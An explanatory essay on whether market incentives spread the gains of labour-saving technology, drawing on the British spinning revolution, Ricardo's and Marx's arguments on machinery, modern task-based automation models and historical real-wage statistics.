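# Do market incentives spread the gains from labour-saving technology? The historical record

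## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Labour-saving technology is any machine or method that lets people produce the same output in fewer hours of work. Examples include spinning machines, threshing machines, automatic telephone exchanges and industrial robots. Firms adopt such technology to cut costs and seldom consider general welfare. But people in industrial countries live far better than their ancestors did in 1760, and machines account for much of the improvement. Economists and historians have argued for two centuries about how dependably such gains reach most people, how long they take and who loses in the meantime. They also argue about whether the gains are spread by market incentives, meaning the effects of profit and competition on firms, inventors and workers, or by law, taxation and collective action.

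### Where the gain from spinning machines went

Hand spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming around 1770. Spinners, most of them women, twisted wool, flax or cotton fibre into yarn on a wheel at home. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, puts their number at about 700,000, or 8% of the population. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) estimates that up to a fifth of all women and children spun. Inventors then mechanised the work within a few decades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. That fell to 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine of about 1780 that spun many threads at once, and to 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795.

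The owner of a machine can keep such a saving as profit. Harley recounts in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* that Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, did this for more than a decade. Buyers can also receive the saving as lower prices. Rivals challenged Arkwright's patent, it lapsed in the early 1780s, and new mills quickly brought down the price of yarn. In Harley's series, the price of one medium-fine cotton yarn, adjusted for the cost of living, fell from 168 pence a pound in the early 1780s to 20 pence in the mid-1820s.

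Workers can receive the gain as higher pay. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. Handloom weavers, who turned the suddenly cheap yarn into cloth, also earned far more for some years.

New jobs are another route, but accounts of them conflict. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat an older conclusion by the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond that expanding trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, many of them into weaving. Schneider's count suggests otherwise. In 1851, less than 1% of the British population worked in jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Of 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey in the 1830s, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Geography probably explains part of the conflict,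 because mills and looms clustered in a few districts, mainly in the north, while spinners had lived all over the country. Schneider's evidence is much stronger for the places the mills never reached, because it covers so many of them.

Finally, the state can tax the gain and spend the revenue. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing spinning machines because they replaced workers. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the national government then did nothing. The only public money the spinners got was parish poor relief, and contemporaries widely blamed its soaring cost on the loss of spinning.

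### Four claims that often pass for one

Someone who says that machines benefit everybody may mean any of these:

1. The gains eventually reach most people.
2. They do so within a working lifetime.
3. The people who lose their work to the machine end up no worse off than they would have been without it.
4. Market incentives alone bring this about.

Hardly any economists now dispute that the gains of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached most people. Clark Nardinelli, surveying the debate for Econlib, calculates that the real incomes of the poorest 65% of Britons rose by more than 70% between 1760 and 1860, although their share of total income fell from 29% to 25%. Economists still disagree about when the improvement came. Pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists see one by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier.

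A man who started work at fifteen in 1800 was fifty-five in 1840, and had worked through the whole of what the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause, the decades when British output per worker grew but real wages hardly did. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the standard view, that productivity growth is ultimately good for workers, depends heavily on the word "ultimately". They cite Joel Mokyr, an economic historian on the optimistic side, and two co-authors, who concede that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, illustrates the point with a worker who is about to lose a job to a robot and is told to rejoice because a great-great-great-grandchild will benefit.

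Average wages can rise quickly without benefiting the people who lost work to new technology. The women who lost their spinning work and the people who later found jobs in the mills were mostly different people, living in different places. A fifty-year-old spinner in Suffolk could have gained nothing even if national wages had doubled in ten years.

The claim about markets is the hardest to test, because markets have never operated alone in any period. Acemoglu and Johnson reject the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that higher productivity automatically brings higher wages. They partly blame the poor early record on politics, since fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. If the state held wages down by suppressing unions, the bad decades were not a fair test of free markets. They also didn't test markets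 without a safety net, because the parishes fed the poor throughout.

Much of the disagreement over machinery arises because people are defending different items on this list. One writer can point to modern living standards and another to the hand spinners, and both can be right. Some disagreements remain even after the items are separated. Schneider and Mokyr have a factual disagreement about whether new technology has ever put very large numbers of people out of work for long.

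### Productivity, wages, shares and profits

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The real wage is a worker's pay adjusted for the prices of the things workers consume. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land. The profit rate is a year's profit divided by the capital invested.

These can move in different directions at once. Suppose ten spinners in a workshop each earn £80 a year and together make 1,000 bundles of yarn, which sell at £1 each. For simplicity, the fibre is free. The owner has £1,000 invested, and spends another £1,000 on a machine that never wears out and lets five people do the same work. The price of yarn stays at £1 for a while, until rivals buy the machine too and competition lowers the price to 80p.

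| | Before the machine | Machine, old price | Machine, after competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bundles per worker | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Sales | £1,000 | £1,000 | £800 |
| Wages | £800 | £400 | £400 |
| Profit | £200 | £600 | £400 |
| Profit rate | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Labour share | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Real wage of those still employed (index) | 100 | 100 | 102 |

Productivity has doubled, and the profit rate has returned to where it began. The labour share has fallen by thirty percentage points, but the real wage of the five remaining workers has risen slightly. It has risen by only 2% because we assume that yarn takes up a tenth of their spending.

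Measured against yarn itself, their £80 has gone from 80 bundles to 100, a rise of 25%. This is the product wage: pay measured against the prices of what the economy produces, which in this toy economy is only yarn. The product wage governs the labour share, by simple division:

labour share = (wage × workers) ÷ (price × output) = product wage ÷ labour productivity

In the workshop, the labour share is 80 ÷ 100 before the machine and 100 ÷ 200 after competition. The labour share falls whenever the product wage grows more slowly than productivity. The real wage can move differently from both, for instance if bread gets dearer while yarn gets cheaper. Two historians studying the same decades can therefore disagree about whether workers gained if one looks at real wages and the other at the labour share.

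Recent American figures diverge in a similar way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Real hourly pay fell 0.1% over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The labour share was at a record low of 52.8% in that quarter. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). One year of pay data is weak evidence, and a falling labour share alone is not enough to show that machines are the cause.

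### Winners who could pay and winners who do

Once competition has lowered prices in the imagined workshop, buyers are £200 a year better off, because each of 1,000 bundles costs 20p less. The owner's extra £200 of profit is only the normal 20% return on the machine. But five spinners have lost £80 each, or £400 in all. If they never work again, the buyers' £200 cannot cover the loss, and the machine has made this small society poorer (leaving aside the value of free time). If they find other work at £60 a year, they lose £100 between them, and the buyers could hand over that £100 and still be £100 ahead. So the case for a labour-saving machine depends heavily on whether the workers it replaces find other work, and at what pay.

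Economists call a change a potential Pareto improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It is an actual Pareto improvement only if some people gain and nobody loses, which usually means that somebody pays the compensation. The entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law traces the first test to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. Kaldor's example was the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Repeal helped people who ate bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that economists need only show that compensation is possible, and that whether to pay it is a political question.

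Hicks (1939) noted in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that reformers usually overcame the losers' opposition, that the losers went uncompensated, and that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". Even so, Hicks did not want compensation in every case. In a footnote, Hicks considered the argument that losers should have allowed for the risk, and thought it probably decisive for changes such as inventions. That argument is hard to apply to hand spinners, because few people who learned to spin in the 1750s could have foreseen a machine that would do the work of more than a hundred of them.

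The test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, the winners may be able to compensate the losers for making it, while the losers could also compensate the winners for reversing it, so each situation counts as better than the other. A more common mistake is to equate a larger total with social welfare, and Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, argue that defenders of free trade do this and so overlook lasting harm to workers. Anyone who cites a rise in national income as proof that a machine left nobody worse off makes the same mistake.

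### A short chronology

- From about 1760, Britain mechanises the spinning of cotton, and later of wool and flax. Power looms spread from the 1810s.
- From about 1830, railways and steam power spread. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that new kinds of work for people became widespread only after about 1850.
- From about 1870, electricity, steel and chemicals transform industry in Europe and the United States, and the moving assembly line follows in the 1910s.
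- From about 1950, firms adopt computers, then industrial robots, and from about 1980 the personal computer.
- From the early 2020s, AI systems that write text and computer code come into general use.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

British income per person, in 1970 US dollars, rose from about $400 in 1760 to $500 in 1830, on estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Nardinelli reports. That rise alone doesn't show how much the spinning machine, the mule and the steam engine raised incomes, because Britain also fought long wars in those years, paid high taxes for them, suffered bad harvests and had a fast-growing population to feed. To find the effect of the machines, one has to compare what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people in the same years without them. Mokyr attempted this in a simulation and found that,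 without the new technology, population growth could have cut income per person substantially. If that is right, the machines brought a large benefit even though income rose slowly. The result depends on the quality of the model, since nobody can observe a Britain that never mechanised.

The same reasoning can lower the estimate of the harm that machines did. Schneider compared the same places in the surveys of about 1770 and the replies of the 1830s. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, and only one reported that it was scarce or irregular. By the 1830s half reported only little or irregular work, and spinning had disappeared from all of them. But Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that demand for labour in arable farming was falling over the same period, so the machines cannot account for all of the lost work. Still, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without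 being asked, which ties much of the lost work to the machines.

The cotton industry's size also makes national averages hard to interpret. Harley argues that the industry was too small, and too weakly linked to other trades, to affect the whole economy much in its early decades. A national average from 1800 therefore mostly reflects farms, workshops and domestic service that new machines had not affected.

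The four claims also require different comparisons. The claims about gains to most people, soon or late, require comparing a country with how it would have fared without the machines. The claim about displaced workers requires comparing them with how they would have fared if their trade had survived. The claim about markets requires comparing the effects of the same machine under different laws. The closest available substitute is to compare countries or periods, which is only a rough test because countries with different laws also differ in many other ways.

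## What economic theory predicts when a machine replaces workers

Many economists of the early nineteenth century believed that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would soon find new ones. Karl Marx, who thought they were wrong, called this the theory of compensation, and economists still use the name. David Ricardo gave one of the clearest accounts of it at the start of "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821 to explain why he no longer believed it.

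Ricardo used the example of a machine that lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, when buyers want only twice as many. Half of the stocking makers lose their jobs. Their employer still has the capital that used to pay them and wants to earn a return on it, so he hires people to make something else. Ricardo had been confident that the new product would sell, because he agreed with Adam Smith that the desire for clothes, houses and furniture has no limit, unlike the desire for food, which is limited by the stomach. Competition also lowers the price of stockings for everyone who buys them, including workers.

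Other writers added that building the machines creates jobs in engineering, and that people who spend less on stockings have more to spend on other things.

All this assumes that the money that used to pay wages will still be spent on wages, but the employer may have spent it on the machine.

### Ricardo's capitalist

As late as 1819, Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind. The economist John Barton had put the opposite case to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. He then entered Parliament and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws, at a time when handloom weavers were protesting about their collapsing earnings. Nobody has found a document that records when he changed his mind, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

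His new argument rests on one numerical example. A capitalist who farms and makes necessities has £20,000 of capital: £7,000 in buildings and tools, and £13,000 in food and other necessities to support his workers for a year. That year the workers produce £15,000 of food and necessities. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this, a 10% profit on his whole capital, and keeps £13,000 to start again.

One year he sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500. The other half produce food and necessities as usual, so the output of these goods falls from £15,000 to £7,500. After consuming the usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages.

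| | Before the machine | Year of building | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | under construction | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages at start of year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist still owns £20,000 of capital and earns £2,000 a year, which buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper. But the fund for wages has shrunk by 58%. Ricardo called the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce. Employers decide whether to install a machine based on the net produce, but the number of people they can employ depends on the gross produce. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

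Ricardo's example depends on assumptions that he left unstated. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found them by rebuilding the example with modern production theory. In their version the machine suits only land that is better than the worst land in use, so the rate of profit stays at 10% and landlords end up collecting the machine's extra yield as rent. Whether the displaced workers are all re-employed then depends on what the landlords buy. An extra yield of £8,250 a year is enough if the landlords spend the rent on luxuries that workers make by hand, but it may not be if making the luxuries also takes fixed capital. Freni and Salvadori argue that strong assumptions make the mechanism visible and do not imply that it is rare. The assumptions do not show how common it is, and Ricardo said that he wished to prove only that such a loss may happen.

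Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that the harm comes from the expense of building the machine, and that the machine's productive power is a benefit to set against it. In his example, a machine produces wages for only thirteen men, where twenty men had produced wages for twenty-six. A machine that produced wages for thirty would have enlarged the fund for labour, and so would one that the capitalist had built out of profits instead of capital. In Ricardo's example, the capitalist could do this by saving, say, £1,000 of profit a year for seven and a half years. The wage fund would then stay at £13,000, and nobody would lose a job while the machine was being built.

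Ricardo had conceded most of this already. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden discovery "to elucidate the principle", but that real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect where people invest new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the extra savings to restore the demand for labour before long. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Joel Mokyr and his co-authors read the chapter as optimistic about the long run for this reason. On that reading, Ricardo gave up only the claim that workers lose nothing in the meantime.

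### Marx and the reserve army

Marx, in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, attacked the optimists with an example much like Ricardo's. A carpet manufacturer spends £3,000 a year on raw material and £3,000 on wages for 100 men. He dismisses fifty of them and spends their £1,500 on machinery. This leaves no capital to employ the dismissed men elsewhere, because all of it has gone into the machinery. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ about sixteen men, and in practice fewer, since some of the money would have to buy materials for them to work on.

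Marx argued that machine-making cannot create enough jobs to replace those lost. The £1,500 that buys a machine covers the machine-maker's materials and profit as well as wages, whereas all of it was previously paid to carpet-makers as wages. The machine also lasts for years, so the mechanics who build machines have steady work only if manufacturers keep replacing workers with them. If total output stays the same, the labour needed to produce it, including the labour that goes into the machine and its coal, must fall, or the product would be no cheaper. This holds as long as machine-makers earn roughly what the displaced workers earned.

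Dismissed workers also buy less. Marx thought that the shops and farms that had supplied them would then lose sales and dismiss workers too, so job losses would spread to trades that had no new machines.

Marx accepted that machinery could create jobs elsewhere. Cheap yarn had at first raised the earnings of handloom weavers, and railways, telegraphs and gasworks were new industries. But in the 1861 census of England and Wales he found only 94,145 people working in five such industries, compared with 1,208,648 servants. Some of these industries were still very new when the census was taken.

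Later in *Capital* (1867), Marx used the example to forecast that as capitalists accumulated capital, they would spend a growing share of it on machines and materials and a shrinking share on wages. If the ratio went from 1:1 to 7:1, wages would fall from half of all capital to an eighth, and total capital would have to quadruple to keep the wage bill the same. Marx expected employment to keep growing, but the supply of workers to grow faster. The surplus of unemployed and half-employed people, which he called the "industrial reserve army", would hold wages down. If wages rose anyway, employers would buy more machines. He gave the example of English farming in the 1850s, when wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings a week to eight and farmers responded with machinery that soon made labourers plentiful again.

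From this he derived his "absolute general law": the greater a society's wealth, the larger its reserve army and the more widespread its poverty. He added that many circumstances modify the law, which makes it hard to refute. Without those modifications, it fits Nardinelli's figures badly, since the real incomes of poorer Britons rose. The figures fit better with the idea that workers would fall behind relative to the rich, because poorer Britons' share of income fell.

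### How easily capital replaces labour

Later economists mostly gave up the idea of a fixed fund for wages, because employers can also pay workers from current sales or borrowing. They asked instead how easily capital can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Firms mainly use capital and labour together when the elasticity is below one, as with a lorry and its driver, and mainly substitute one for the other when it is above one.

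Suppose workers receive 60% of income and capital per worker doubles. In the usual textbook model, where the elasticity σ is constant, the doubling multiplies the ratio of capital's share to labour's share by 2 to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The table gives the results for three values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | 75% | +56% |
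| 1 | +32% | 60% | +32% |
| 2 | +36% | 51% | +17% |

As capital becomes more abundant, its return falls most when machines cannot easily replace workers, because each extra machine then needs a worker whom firms must compete to hire. Allen's explanation of Engels' pause also depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

The wage rises in every row. In a model with only these two inputs, more capital can never lower the average wage. Even if machines could replace workers perfectly, the wage would stay the same. So the model can describe a falling labour share, but not a machine that makes workers in general poorer. The power loom is hard to fit into this model because it did the handloom weaver's job rather than giving the weaver better equipment.

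### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses a model designed for cases where machines replace workers. In the model, production consists of many tasks. Making a shirt, for instance, involves spinning, weaving, cutting, sewing, packing and keeping the accounts. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

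When a machine takes over a task in making shirts, the people who did it have to look for work in the remaining tasks, and their competition pushes wages down (the displacement effect). But shirts now cost less to make, so firms sell more of them and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, and buyers have money left over for the products of other industries. This productivity effect pushes wages up. Firms may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, as when the telegraph created the job of telegraph operator. In this model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, while automation lowers the labour share and may raise or lower wages.

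Wages can fall while productivity rises because firms base hiring on what one more worker would add, and give little weight to output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson call these marginal and average productivity, and point out that they need not move together. An automatic mill with a single attendant has very high output per worker, but its owner has no reason to hire a second attendant.

The definition of the labour share, rearranged, shows how large the productivity effect has to be:

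average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is £100 and the labour share is 0.60, so the average wage is £60. Automation then cuts the labour share to 0.54. To keep the average wage at £60, output per worker has to reach £60 ÷ 0.54, or £111.11. Productivity must rise by more than 11% before the average wage rises.

| Rise in output per worker | Average wage, labour share now 0.54 | Change in wage |
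|---|---|---|
| 1% | £54.54 | −9.1% |
| 5% | £56.70 | −5.5% |
| 11.1% | £60.00 | 0 |
| 20% | £64.80 | +8.0% |

This is the product wage. If the machines mainly cheapen things that workers buy, the real wage does better than the table suggests.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits the effect of AI on wages in the same way, into a gain from higher output per worker and a loss from labour's falling share of income. Wages rise in its main case, where AI and workers complement each other, though income still shifts towards capital. They fall if AI can replace workers perfectly, because adding more AI then affects wages much as adding many workers would.

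In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages depend on a different elasticity, which measures how easily one task can replace another in making the final product. If the product needs every task, machines keep spreading to more of them, the productivity gain and the displacement eventually cancel exactly, and wages stagnate. If producers can readily use more of one task and less of another, automation may stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep growing. Easy substitution between tasks can therefore help wages, even though easy substitution of machines for people hurts them.

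### Why mediocre machines are the worst for wages

The worst machine for wages is one that saves a firm just enough to be worth installing. If a task costs £10 in wages, a profit-seeking firm will replace the worker with a machine that does it for £9.80 or with one that does it for £2. The £2 machine saves £8, which can lower prices and pay for hiring elsewhere. The £9.80 machine displaces the same worker but saves only 20p, so its productivity effect is one-fortieth as large. A machine that costs £10.20 would displace no one, because no firm would buy it.

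Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. The comparison assumes that both machines take over the same tasks. The better machine may take over many more tasks, in which case it can displace more people than the mediocre one.

The pessimistic result has an important exception. Acemoglu and Johnson note that wages must rise with productivity if production has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and the cost of capital stays the same however much of it firms use. Competition then holds owners of capital to the going rate of return, so the saving goes to workers. Under these conditions, even the £9.80 machine would raise the average wage a little. This suggests that average wages are most at risk while capital is scarce and machines are expensive, and that the danger may pass once the supply of savings and machines has caught up with demand. The model does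 not predict how many years that takes.

### When a mechanised trade gains jobs

Ricardo's stocking makers lost their jobs because sales only doubled while output per worker quadrupled. Whether sales keep up depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that 1,000 weavers each make 100 yards of cloth a year, which sells at £1 a yard. A better loom doubles what each weaver makes, wages stay the same and are the only cost, and competition halves the price to 50p. How many weavers the trade then needs depends on the buyers:

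| Elasticity of demand | Yards sold | Weavers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 283,000 | 1,414 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 141,000 | 707 |

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gives the general rule that each 1% rise in productivity changes employment in a trade by a percentage equal to the price elasticity of demand minus one. The trade gains jobs if the elasticity is above one and loses them if it is below one. In Ricardo's stocking example, the elasticity is one half if the price of stockings fell in line with the labour needed to make them.

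Bessen estimated the elasticity for three American industries over more than a century.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in all three grew for decades and then shrank, while machines improved throughout. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but people consumed 100 times as much cotton cloth. Ignoring imports and exports, that implies more than three times as many workers. Mills weaving cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition explains part of that fall.

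Bessen argues in *Automation and jobs* that people eventually have enough of a product. In the early nineteenth century an ordinary adult owned one set of clothes, so when cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes, and further price cuts hardly changed what they bought.

Bessen's evidence challenges the idea that mediocre machines are the main danger. He finds that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when jobs were increasing and when they were disappearing. In his view, productivity growth affects how fast employment changes, while demand determines whether it rises or falls. This is a strong objection for a single industry but a weaker one for a whole economy, because workers who leave cotton mills can go to trades where demand is still growing. His three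 industries are also among the great successes of manufacturing, so they provide little evidence about goods for which demand was never large, however cheap they became.

A growing trade also need not rehire the people it displaced, as the hand spinners found. Marx made the same objection to the optimists. He said that discharged workers were worth little outside their old trade, and that every industry also drew in new recruits each year.

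### Why firms may automate too much

A worker's loss doesn't prove that a firm has automated too much, because buyers may gain as much or more. Economists say that private and social incentives diverge only when the firm gains from a change that reduces the total benefit to society. This can happen in several ways.

A firm can profit from a machine that leaves society worse off. The simplest case arises when a worker earns more in one job than anyone else would pay. Suppose that a union or a rare skill has raised a printer's pay to £100 a week, and that the printer's next best job would pay £70, the value of the work done there. If a machine can do the printing for £85 a week, the firm saves £15 by installing it. But society uses £85 of resources to free labour worth £70, so it is £15 worse off. The printer loses £30, twice what the firm gains.

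Inventors have reason to look for jobs where labour is expensive, since a machine that replaces it is easier to sell. Ricardo wrote that machinery and labour "are in constant competition", and that machines often become worth using only once wages rise. He thought this was why employers had less reason to use machines in America, where food was easy to produce, than in England, where food was expensive. Saving labour is useful to everyone when wages are high because labour is scarce, but if they are high because the workers bargained well, much of the saving may simply be pay those workers have lost.

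Displaced workers may also be unable to borrow. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) models an economy where people need time to move to new work and cannot borrow enough to live on while they do. They most need money just after the machine arrives, when their income is lowest, but firms have no reason to take that into account and so automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government that cannot fully fix the borrowing problem by redistributing money should slow automation down, even if it cares nothing about equality. They calculate that the best speed is considerably slower than the one markets produce. This argument for slowing automation would not apply if workers could borrow freely against their future wages.

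Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, revive Marx's point that dismissed workers stop buying. Suppose a worker earns £100 and AI can do the job for £30, so the firm saves £70 by automating. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from other sources and spends half of any income on the goods this industry sells, so the industry loses £35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the one that automates loses only £3.50 of that, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore gains by automating whatever the others do, even if all of them can see the result coming. With very many firms, and with each further task harder to automate than the last, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. A monopolist would not automate too much in this way, because it would bear the whole £35 loss.

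This result is odd because economists usually count on competition to make firms serve the public. The result depends on the saved money leaving the industry. In the basic model, wages are fixed and owners spend nothing on the industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. But money that leaves one industry can raise sales in another, so a single-industry model is poorly suited to judging whether the whole economy loses.

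The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms. A tax on profits would not work in the model because it takes a share of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. To set the right automation tax, a government would need to know before the machines arrive how much of their pay displaced workers will recover.

### The costs of holding machines back

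The argument that competition passes savings on to buyers still holds. Ricardo kept that part of his earlier opinion, and workers are buyers too. The £9.80 machine does little for anyone, but the £2 machine can make a product affordable to people who have never owned one. A rule against installing machines will block both kinds unless officials can tell them apart in advance.

Ricardo also warned that a country could not safely discourage machinery, since its capital would go abroad. Investing in a machine at home reduces the demand for labour somewhat, but people still have to build and run the machine, whereas capital sent abroad employs nobody at home. If other countries used the machine and Britain did not, Britain would also trade on worse terms. It might exchange goods that took two days of labour for foreign goods that took one, when the machine would have let it make its own goods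 in one day too.

This is a good argument against one country banning machines that its rivals use. It is weaker when many countries act together, and it is no argument against letting firms use the machines while the state supports displaced workers. It also doesn't settle how fast firms should adopt the machines, the question Beraja and Zorzi raise.

Markets may also produce too few new machines. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth to society, so some useful machines probably never get invented because the inventor could not earn enough from them. An economy can have too little invention overall and still have too much of it aimed at replacing well-paid workers.

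### Numbers that theory cannot supply

Marco Vivarelli's *Innovation and Employment* surveys two centuries of this debate and concludes that compensation always operates, but that nobody can assume it will replace all the lost jobs. Finding out whether it did in a given case requires figures on how far prices fell, how much more people bought, and what the displaced workers earned in their next jobs. For a whole country, the most informative figures are output per worker and the labour share over the same years.

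Few statistics record tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use industry data to estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks and how fast new tasks have appeared. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. But the labour share can also fall because unions weaken or firms gain power over prices, and a method that infers changes in tasks from labour shares may count some of that fall as automation.

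Bargaining is hard to measure, and most of these models leave it out. In many of them, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that when employers and workers bargain over pay, firms may take most of the gain from a new machine if workers have little bargaining power, and that technology that makes supervision easier can weaken workers further. Two countries could therefore install the same machine, with the same effect on output, and end up with different wages because their workers differ in bargaining power.

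For the workers a machine replaces, timing may matter most. Ricardo expected new savings to restore the demand for labour "soon", but did not say how many years this would take.

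## National statistics on wages and output in industrialising Britain

On the best-known reading of the national figures, Ricardo's "soon" took about forty years in Britain. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The early output figures come from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, and the wage figures from an index Charles Feinstein published in 1998. If these figures are right, workers received little of the gain for two generations. Wages then grew faster than output for the next two generations, but in 1900 they were still about 10% lower than if they had kept pace with output since 1780. Economic historians have since revised both numbers in the first row, and they disagree about what caused the gap.

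### How historians build a real-wage series

No government office recorded average pay or the cost of living in 1800, so historians take wage figures from the account books of farms, estates and builders and average them across trades. They divide the average by a price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods that workers bought. If money wages rise by 50% and the basket costs 34% more, the real wage has risen by 12%.

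Small errors in the price index can greatly change the estimated rise in real wages. If the basket in that example had cost 27% more, the real wage would have risen by 18%. Two versions of the British series for 1780 to 1840 differ by exactly this much. Feinstein's price index gives a rise of 12%, and Allen's revised index, applied to the same money wages, gives 18%. Gregory Clark, the most optimistic of the recent estimators, gets 46.5%. Allen attributes Clark's result mainly to a new price index, and argues that an index combining the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's. The two also differ in their rents. Clark took house rents from new lettings, which respond to inflation sooner than sitting tenants' rents, so his rent index runs well ahead of Feinstein's around 1800.

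Most surviving records give pay by the day, and historians have usually multiplied it by 250 to estimate annual income. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) question this assumption in *Unreal wages?*. Scattered evidence puts the working year as low as 165 days in medieval times and as high as 330 during the Industrial Revolution. At two shillings a day, a man earns £25 in 250 days and £33 in 330.

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments made between 1260 and 1850 to men hired by the year. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the cost of Allen's "respectable" basket, with 2,500 calories a day, linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and an allowance for rent. Dividing a year's pay by the going day rate shows how many days a day labourer had to work to earn as much. That number rises from fewer than 150 at times in the Middle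 Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Treating it as the number of days labourers actually worked assumes that they earned about as much over a year as men on yearly contracts, which is plausible but hard to check.

Feinstein's index is less affected by this error because it measures earnings rather than daily rates. But a longer working year also inflates output per worker, and Allen concedes that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from extra work.

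The largest omission is women and children. Humphries and Weisdorf's series covers only men, and Feinstein's index, an average for manual workers, does not show what a family's members earned together. Humphries and Weisdorf find that before the nineteenth century an unskilled man's pay could not keep an average family of two adults and three children at the respectable standard. Such families needed other earnings, which many got from spinning, and a series of men's wages does not show the loss of that income. Coverage is also uneven across the country, as only 14% of the yearly payments come from the north, where most of the mills were.

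### When wages fell behind

Allen's annual growth rates show when the gap opened:

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

In the thirty years after 1800, output per worker grew by about a fifth while real wages did not grow. Wages then began to rise but still lagged behind output per worker, mostly in the 1830s.

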